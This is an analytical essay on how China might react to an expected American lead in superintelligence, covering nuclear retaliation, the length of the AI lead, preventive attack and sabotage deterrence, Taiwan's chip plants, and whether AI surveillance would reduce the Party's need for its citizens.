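Fearon's conclusion applies to countries that have arranged their forces to survive an attack, so it matters how well China has done this. Beijing does not publish the size of its arsenal. In its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department estimated that China's arsenal was in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, according to the US government.

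China can launch nuclear weapons from silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. It has built about 300 new silos in its northern deserts, but their positions are easy to see from space. Its six ballistic missile submarines are noisier than American ones. Its ability to retaliate therefore depends especially on the mobile launchers, which can hide in tunnels and move between sites. Better AI analysis of satellite images would make these launchers easier to find.

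Even a very successful first strike on China could leave the United States exposed to nuclear retaliation. Suppose China has 600 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, and China launches the remaining six at American cities. If missile defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one got through. To bring that below 1%, the defences would have to stop each warhead more than 99.8% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a better strike combined with a better defence would reduce the danger, but American leaders would still have to risk at least one city on estimates that nobody could check.

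China is already taking some of the countermeasures Fearon describes. In 2021 it tested a system that sends a weapon partway around the Earth before releasing it, so that the weapon can approach from unexpected directions. The Pentagon also reports that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. China started this build-up for other reasons, including American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, so it does not show that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence. It would still make an AI-assisted first strike harder. However, launching on warning leaves less time to notice that the warning is false.

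The Chinese army's published plans for AI are mostly about conventional war. They centre on "intelligentized" warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), which Chinese strategists expect to follow today's warfare between networked forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In practice, this means drones that operate in groups, software that picks out targets from sensor data, and tools that help commanders decide faster than their opponents. The Pentagon describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in American forces for Chinese units to strike jointly. None of this requires superintelligence, although more capable AI would help with all of it.

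The army may struggle to carry out such plans. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and the purges have removed many of the senior officers who would have to reorganise it. China's factories are a much stronger asset. Fearon suggests the greatest military benefits of AI may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and China already produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value. If production is the main constraint on weapons, China might gain more from a slightly weaker model than the United States would from the best one.

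### How long a lead would last

A military lead is useful only until the other side can counter it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1946 it had only about nine bombs. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

Most estimates of the American lead over China in AI are much shorter than four years. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its previous estimate of three months. This only roughly measures the gap between the two countries. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but some are American, and Chinese companies keep some models closed.

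How far open models lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that holds for Epoch's index, the four-month gap it shows would be closer to eight months.

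After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump claimed that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not say how he measured the lead. PolitiFact had reported in January that industry leaders and experts put Chinese models only a few months behind, and Stanford researchers quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* thought China had nearly erased the American lead. Trump could have been thinking of chips, where the American lead is larger, or of models that companies had not released. He also had a reason to choose a high number, because he was explaining why he would not slow down or share technology with China.

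A short lead could grow if AI sped up research. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster in the United States four months before it does in China. In those four months, the United States makes progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. China's research then speeds up too, but China remains behind by that amount. If the initial lead is longer, it grows in the same way.

| Estimate of the lead | Calendar time | Progress at the old pace, if research runs ten times faster |
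|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average of open against closed models | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture test | 7 months | 5 years and 10 months |
| Trump, lowest figure | 12 months | 10 years |
| Trump, highest figure | 24 months | 20 years |

Only the highest of these reaches the 20- to 30-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks decided the Gulf War. Research would have to run 60 times faster to turn a four-month lead into a 20-year one. The Gulf War is therefore weak evidence for his claim that a lead of months could be decisive, which depends instead on a sudden jump in ability, such as superhuman hacking.

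Even 40 months of extra research would not put weapons in the field. A new weapon might take two years to research and design, and three more to build, test and train people to use. Ten times faster research would cut the first two years to about ten weeks, but the project would still take more than three years. The American B-21 bomber took eight years from contract to first flight. Long before the new weapon was ready, China would have reached the same level of AI and could be working on countermeasures. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up factories too, which would shorten the wait, but building the robots would also take time.

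Theft could shorten the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the top level would protect an AI company from the best-equipped states. Most estimates put the leading companies at level two or three, and reaching the top level would take far longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner also sees this danger, and predicted in 2024 that American companies would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within one to two years and promptly leak them to China. He therefore wants much tighter security, and his forecast of a decisive American lead depends on it.

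A country that steals a model does not also get the owner's chips. If the owner could run a million copies as researchers and the thief had chips for only a hundred thousand, the thief would still fall behind in research. China's shortage of advanced chips would limit what it could do with a stolen model in this way. Better AI might also help companies protect their models, though it would help thieves too.

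Neither government can measure the other's position with much confidence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Chinese military planners must therefore decide whether to prepare for a four-month American lead or a two-year one. Preparing for two years could waste money on unneeded launchers and decoys, but preparing for four months could leave China unable to retaliate if the lead is longer. The planners therefore have good reason to prepare for the longer lead even if they doubt Trump's figure.

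## What Beijing might do if it expected to lose

Chinese leaders who expected the United States to reach superintelligence first could speed up their own projects, steal American models, strengthen their nuclear forces or try to negotiate limits. They could also attack the American project, openly or in secret, or move against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. Military Strategy Magazine traces the temptation back at least 2,500 years, to the wars between Greek city-states, and finds the same elements each time: shifting power, fear of the future, and strong voices warning of disaster unless the country strikes.

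### Why a declining state may attack early

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would usually do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that one reason they may fail to is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to be restrained later. If Washington promised never to use superintelligence to disarm China or bring down the Party, a later president with a decisive strategic advantage could break the promise, and nobody would be strong enough to enforce it. Even a sincere promise would therefore do little to reassure Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when rivals cannot bind themselves.

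The Party might find such a promise even harder to believe than most governments would. Its leaders already suspect the West of instigating uprisings, and they rank the regime's survival above other security goals. They could fear an American superintelligence even if they were sure it would never be used to take Chinese territory.

Rendall and colleagues cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) for the claim that states have gone to war out of fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Copeland argues that great powers start major wars mainly when they are strong but expect a steep and unavoidable decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared a Russian military expansion due for completion in 1917. The comparison with China is imperfect, because China's overall power has been growing for decades. For Copeland's argument to apply, its leaders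 would have to believe that superintelligence was about to reverse that trend.

China has sometimes used force when its position was getting worse. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that it tended to do so in territorial disputes when its hold on the disputed land was weakening, as before the 1962 war with India. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had a vastly larger nuclear arsenal. But these were limited border fights, and attacking America's most valuable technology would be far riskier.

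### A worked case

A simple calculation shows what a preventive attack depends on. Imagine that a state now holds something worth 1 today and *F* in the future, such as its freedom to run its own affairs. If it attacks now, it wins with probability *p* and keeps both, and if it loses it gets nothing. War costs *c* either way. If it waits, it enjoys the 1 for now. Later, its rival will threaten to take the rest, and the state can either give in or fight with a different probability of winning, *p′*. Attacking now is better than waiting if

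(1 + *F*)*p* − *c* > 1 + max(*Fp′* − *c*, 0).

The last term is the better of fighting later and giving in. Suppose *F* is 10, *p* is 0.2 and *p′* is 0, so the state has a one-in-five chance of winning today and none later. Attacking is then worth 2.2 − *c* and waiting is worth 1, so attacking is better only if *c* is below 1.2. A state can therefore have reason to start a war it will probably lose, if fighting would do it little harm and it would have no chance of winning later.

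If a nuclear war did 20 units of harm to the state, attacking would make no sense even with certain victory, because the state could gain at most 11.

| Assumptions | Highest cost of war at which attacking now pays |
|---|---|
| *F* = 10, *p* = 0.2, *p′* = 0 | 1.2 |
| The same, but *p* = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The same as the first row, but *F* = 100 | 19.2 |
| The same as the first row, but *p′* = 0.2 | Attacking never pays |

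The last row shows why it matters so much whether an American lead would last. If Chinese leaders thought they could catch up by copying or stealing models, they would have a reason to wait. If war cost 1, even a 12% chance of winning later would make waiting as good as attacking.

Leaders who saw defeat as the end of the regime might value the future much more highly than 10. In the first row, *F* would have to exceed 104 before an attack with a loss of 20 made sense. However, nuclear war could also end Party rule, so leaders who put an enormous value on the regime's survival would have to count nuclear war as an enormous loss too.

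*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers three scenarios in which pressure to attack early might lead to war over AGI, and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later RAND paper on the same question, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the four variables that matter most. Three correspond roughly to the terms in the calculation: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, and the losses it would bring the attacker. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If they do, they will see less value in peace and less reason to wait.

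### Why a limited attack might seem worth the risk

The cost of 20 applies to a war that certainly becomes nuclear. Leaders who planned a small attack might expect the other side to keep its response small too. If they thought there was a 5% chance of nuclear war, the expected cost of nuclear war would be 1, just below the limit of 1.2 in the first row of the table. A limited attack can therefore look reasonable to leaders who would consider an all-out war irrational, but they might be wrong that the war would stay limited.

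*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. On these assumptions, it argues, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might judge a limited attack less dangerous than letting the project finish. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but the paper points out that this would not rule out a conventional attack, which leaders might also think less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

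Katzke and Futerman name three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they doubt all of them. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then Washington would have no Chinese rival. Washington might hide its progress, but the energy use, supply chains and staff of such a large project would reveal it. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but this would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

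If China could steal American models, it could keep pace and would have less reason to attack. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants for American laboratories could therefore make an attack more tempting if it stopped the theft, because China would lose one of its easiest alternatives to violence.

History gives some reason to doubt that a major power would attack. In the early 1960s American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme, a precedent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also discuss, but they did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, after the border fighting on Zhenbao Island, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites, and one of its diplomats asked an American official how Washington would react. The Soviet Union did not attack, although China's arsenal was still tiny. Israel did bomb nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria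 in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The main counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Rendall and colleagues use to show that governments may risk nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If that war had been certain to turn nuclear, a one-in-three risk would have an expected loss of about 6.7 in the worked case. That is far too high for an attack with a one-in-five chance of success, but with a nine-in-ten chance the acceptable limit rises to 8.9 and the risk becomes worth taking. A Chinese leader would be most dangerous if his advisers had convinced him that an attack would almost certainly work.

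Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI, in which players who were falling behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence about real leaders, because the players do not risk losing their own cities. However, data centres have become real military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those were in third countries, and China would run a much greater risk by attacking data centres inside the United States.

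### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage would harm China less than war would, and it is easier to deny. Suppose in the worked case that sabotaging the American project means a loss of 0.5 for China, has a 30% chance of success, and would preserve the future worth 10 if it succeeded. Its expected net benefit is then 2.5. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 20, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of starting one is below 12.5%. If successful sabotage would only delay the project and preserve a tenth of that future, the expected gain falls to 0.3, and after subtracting the loss of 0.5, China would be 0.2 worse off on average. Sabotage that only delays the project is useful mainly to a country that can catch up in the time it gains.

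In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose turning the temptation to sabotage into a deterrent. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not make the bid.

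*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is already the default. A rival that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control could put everyone at risk. Either outcome would endanger China, so the paper considers it unlikely to sit idle while an American project advanced. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper suggests that governments build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. It also suggests that they distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI and make clear how they would escalate.

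*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, that China would act on that expectation, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Even if each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be only 34%.

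Of the three, the claim that Washington would back down seems especially doubtful. An American president who believed superintelligence brought dominance would have a strong reason to repair the damage and carry on. He might also retaliate against Chinese laboratories, in which case the threat would have caused the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Several critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, and Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes changes that the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

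One difficulty is knowing when to act. No signal as clear as a missile launch separates an ordinary AI project from a bid for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are right that a huge computing project would be hard to hide, but an intelligence explosion could come largely from better software running on the same chips, and satellites would not detect that. China could know that a project existed and still badly misjudge how close the project was to superintelligence.

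Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter a rival. Nuclear deterrence works because retaliation would be devastating however the attacker prepared, but damage to an AI project could be temporary. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop one. The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, put perhaps a thousand centrifuges out of action, but Iran replaced them. If both sides learned to protect their projects from sabotage, deterrence would have to rest on the threat of missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would make it unstable.

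Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect states to be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, so they think it is better to agree on rules that channel the impulse. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. China might sabotage an American project and fail to stop it, leaving the two countries to deal with both a crisis and a superintelligence.

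Some researchers would rather make such attacks unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, by making its AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. If the United States and China could each survive a period of the other's superiority, both would have less reason to strike first.

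Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two sides have unequal forces but each remains vulnerable to the other. China has long lived with a much larger American arsenal on these terms. Superintelligence would threaten this stability if it made the United States invulnerable. If Beijing thinks this way, it could tolerate an American lead in AI as long as China's nuclear forces still worked, and it would have less reason to sabotage every advanced American project than MAIM implies.

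### Taiwan and its chip plants

Taiwan gives Beijing a way to harm American AI without attacking the United States itself. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the West's dependence on the island's chip plants as a serious weakness. A blockade or invasion would probably stop most exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies also depend on Taiwanese chips and would lose a great deal, but the United States would lose more in the most advanced AI, because export controls already prevent China from buying many of the best chips.

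To stop an American superintelligence, though, an attack on Taiwan would have to come early. It would cut off new chips but leave those already in American data centres running. If the United States were four months from superintelligence, losing the next four months of deliveries might make little difference. If it were five years away, losing new chips could be decisive, but Chinese leaders would have to start a war based on a forecast. The evidence that might persuade them would probably arrive too late for the attack to work.

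China's opportunity to use the chip plants in this way is also shrinking. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024 and is expanding there. The more of its production moves abroad, the less an attack on the island would hurt American AI.

Most of China's reasons for wanting Taiwan have nothing to do with AI. The Party considers the island part of China, and American officials have said that Xi told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, which is different from deciding to invade. As long as China's forces in the region are growing faster than those of its opponents, Beijing has reason to wait. If its leaders came to believe that American superintelligence would soon make an invasion impossible, they would lose that reason. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war.

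But the purges have weakened the army, and a failed invasion could endanger the Party, which has told citizens for decades that it will unify the country. Leaders who put regime security first might prefer an uncertain future under American superiority to an immediate defeat that could bring them down.

### Whether doubtful leaders would act

Every argument for a preventive attack depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of war. Xi's published speeches are consistent with this view, since in them he treats AI mainly as an economic and strategic technology. *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion is some evidence against it, but that article is about AI escaping human control, a fear that could lead to talks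 as easily as to an attack.

A RAND paper that Clark (2025) discusses in *Import AI 430* finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), also from RAND, describes exercises in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser on an AGI crisis. Those who saw a large advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. Because they were advising an imaginary American government, their choices are only a rough guide to what China's Politburo would do.

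Clark warns that experts who persuade governments that AI will be enormously powerful may also persuade them that a rival's AI is worth attacking, but that keeping governments ignorant would leave them unprepared. American rhetoric may already be persuading China. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of a race give China clear reason to worry by talking openly about lasting military superiority. A Chinese official could doubt their forecasts and still take them seriously as a statement of what Washington wants.

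Beijing's beliefs could also change suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders who had ignored the subject for years might then have only weeks to understand it and decide what to do, with little time to check whether the reports were true, talk to Washington or plan a limited response.

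China also has to consider that it could be attacked. Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is probably because a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while its rival would have to guess. One American analyst has argued that Washington should in some circumstances consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI. If Beijing took that possibility seriously, it might hide or fortify its most advanced projects, and American intelligence agencies could easily mistake these precautions for a secret race to AGI.

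## How far the Party would still need its citizens

Superintelligence could change the Chinese state's relations with its people even without a war. The Party does not have to win competitive elections, but it relies on about 1.4 billion people to do the country's work, pay for the state and mostly obey it. Some researchers argue that governments look after ordinary people mainly because they rely on them, and that AI could end that reliance.

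### Work, taxes and obedience

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people largely because they need them to function. A government that wants productive workers and willing soldiers has a reason to pay for schools, and historically the same need also pushed many states to extend political rights. Dictatorships need people too, if only to staff the police and the army. Officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the groups it recruits from may have nobody to defend it.

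AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax would come from the companies that owned them, and the state would gain little by educating workers. If machines did most of the policing, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a ruler who sets out to make people powerless, because governments would hand work to AI to save money and keep up with rival states. Rulers would also like AI officials that take no bribes and build no factions, as long as somebody could control them.

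Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion from economics in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies invest in people either because people bring in money or because people can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the first reason disappears, and they expect spending on schools and welfare to disappear too. They treat this as the default outcome, whereas Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a comparable concentration of wealth and power unlikely, though very bad if it happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep the jobs that machines could not do, and with those jobs some bargaining power.

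The Chinese state already depends less directly on wages than most rich democracies do. Personal income tax brings in less than a tenth of its tax revenue, and most of the rest comes from companies and from taxes on goods and services. Beijing could therefore fund its budget for a while if wages fell. But people without wages buy less, so revenue from taxes on goods and services would eventually fall too.

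### What a government gains from welfare

An invented example shows how the two reasons for looking after people combine. Suppose a welfare programme costs the state 100 yuan per citizen. It makes people healthier and more productive, which brings back 60 yuan in tax. It also lowers by half a percentage point the chance that a revolt brings down the government. If the leaders value staying in power at 10,000 yuan per citizen, that protection is worth 50 yuan, so the programme is worth 110 yuan and they keep it. AI could change both the tax gain and the value of the protection.

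| Situation | Extra tax | Protection from revolt | Total value of a programme costing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| AI replaces the workers | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| AI also makes power three times as valuable | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Surveillance also cuts the programme's effect on revolt to 0.1 points | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the second row, losing the tax is enough to make the programme a bad investment. In the third row the programme is worthwhile again, because a government with immense AI wealth has much more to lose in a revolt. That government would keep the programme as long as it lowered the risk of revolt by more than a third of a percentage point. The argument from dependence therefore holds only if AI both replaces workers and makes revolt so unlikely that the government no longer has to buy people off.

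### The comparison with oil states

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource. The rulers of such a state therefore have little financial reason to make their people productive.

Oil states have turned out very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers built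 welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise enriched themselves.

On this evidence China might look more like Oman, because its leaders worry constantly about uprisings. Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that this fear would protect people in an AI economy. Rulers would still have no economic reason to invest in their people, they could return to repression once the danger passed, and AI would let them detect nearly every threat in advance. The first two reasons also applied in Oman, yet its welfare state has lasted for about half a century. The argument therefore depends on the third, which is new.

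Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. Oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse. China has a capable civil service but is not a democracy, and their examples do not really test that combination.

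AI differs from oil in several ways. Drago and Laine stress two that make AI worse for citizens than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Another difference would restrain a Chinese government. An oil state can sell its oil abroad without relying on its own consumers, whereas Chinese companies sell much of what they make to Chinese households. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade with each other in energy, land and robots. That might keep output high, but it would require completely reorganising the Chinese economy, and the state would still need its people's work during the change.

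Drago and Laine also propose that the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue depends on AI companies as heavily as Norway's or Saudi Arabia's depends on oil. China is nowhere near this. Its core AI industry was worth just over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to official figures cited by Rai (2026) in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* That is equivalent to less than 1% of GDP.

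### What surveillance has done so far

China offers better evidence on the second half of the argument, because its police have been buying AI for more than a decade. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost 3 million government contracts for police purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police force in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

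The police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious direct effect on police orders for software. The estimated effect of this unrest was nearly twice as large.

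The study used the weather again to test whether police AI reduced unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI. Where the police also had more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half, but cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run cities. This part of the study is statistically weaker than the part about purchases, and in two of its four main versions the effect of police AI is significant only at the 10% level. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest, because police who can stop a protest may also be able to stop journalists from hearing about it.

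Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces with more AI hired fewer new officers a year later, and that a larger share of those recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a government relies on for control. Police purchases also helped the AI industry. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with high unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. But the researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its progress in AI mainly to repression.

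*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines whether better surveillance makes a government less generous. Xu, a political scientist, argues that dictators provide welfare for everyone partly because they cannot tell which citizens are dangerous, and that once they can, arresting a few people is cheaper than pleasing everybody. He tested this on the Golden Shield, a national police programme that began by linking population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished its first phase by 2005 and about 280 had not, so he could compare how spending changed in the two groups.

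County spending on the police, courts and prosecutors rose 3.6% to 11.6% more where the system was complete, depending on the method. Welfare spending grew more slowly there, ending up about 31 million yuan per county lower than it would otherwise have been. Xu studied a later phase, which added street cameras, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties that piloted the cameras detained nearly twice as many activists as the average county. The gap had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

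Xu's results support the claim that rulers spend less on people they no longer fear. Neither education spending nor the number of pupils changed significantly, which fits the idea that the state still wanted skilled workers even where it worried less about protest. If AI replaced those workers, that reason for funding schools would disappear. But one study of county budgets cannot establish that motive, and farm spending, which also supports production, grew more slowly where the system was complete.

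### How much surveillance still relies on people

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Party's surveillance depends less on advanced technology than on organisation, especially police, local officials and large networks of informants. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe a system that combines digital tools with grassroots organisations. Under Golden Shield, for example, if a blacklisted person bought a train ticket to Beijing to file a complaint, the software alerted the local police, but officers still had to go and stop the traveller.

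The protests of November 2022 showed the limits of such a system. People in several Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns even though cameras and phone tracking were already widespread. Police later traced many of them. Within weeks the government abandoned the lockdowns, which had depended on huge numbers of neighbourhood workers and a cooperative public. The virus was already spreading so fast that the government might have had to end them anyway.

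Recent studies find that people's reactions depend on what they think surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents on four kinds of digital control, from street cameras to more intrusive measures. Everyone read about the benefits, and some also read that the state uses the technology to monitor the public or repress particular people. Respondents weighed the risks and benefits rather than accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole, and some measures lost support when the risks were more obvious. The respondents were internet users, and some may not have said what they thought.

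In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan found that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and each other. The effect fades as people get used to being monitored and revise their view of the risks. Xu, who is more pessimistic about resistance, found in later work summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) that both digital and in-person surveillance discourage political activity. He expects digital surveillance to spread quickly because people notice it less.

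### Whether these results would hold for superintelligence

All of this evidence comes from databases, cameras and facial recognition software. A superintelligence might be able to infer someone's plans from years of messages and purchases, and robots might make the arrest, so the effect could be far greater than anything these studies measured. Their estimates cannot be used to predict how much greater. If the relationship found in *AI-tocracy* were linear, about four standard deviations of extra police AI would make the weather irrelevant to unrest, and with five, good weather for protest would reduce the number of protests. That is absurd, so the finding cannot apply much beyond the range of purchases in the study.

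Better AI could also help the people under surveillance. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and someone could use one to disguise their writing, plan a protest or find out which officials had mishandled a complaint. The state would usually have the advantage, because it would have far more computing power and would control the networks. But Xu's study suggests that people may already have adapted to one generation of tools, and nobody has evidence on how quickly they would adapt to the next. Automating the army raises similar questions about the leaders' own safety.

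### Jobs and the Party's legitimacy

AI might create unrest faster than it helps the police prevent it. Xu notes that stable dictatorships keep many people content by providing order and long-term growth. The Party's claim to rule has rested heavily on both since the late 1970s, and most Chinese families have experienced the growth as better jobs and higher wages.

Young people are already struggling to find work. In October 2026 the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 in cities, excluding students, was 17.2%, according to UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9%, and the overall urban rate was 5.1%. After youth unemployment reached a record 21.3% in mid-2023, the statistics office stopped publishing the figure, then resumed with students excluded, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). The highest rate under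 the new method is 18.9%, in August 2025 and again in August 2026. About 12.7 million students graduated in summer 2026, a record.

These figures do not show mass job losses caused by AI. *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı kasımda yüzde 16,9 oldu* (2025) reports a youth unemployment rate of 17.3% for October 2025, so the rate hardly changed in a year of rapid AI adoption. A weak economy and a record number of graduates could explain why it is so high. But if AI replaces junior office work first, it will hit young people, who already have the most trouble finding work.

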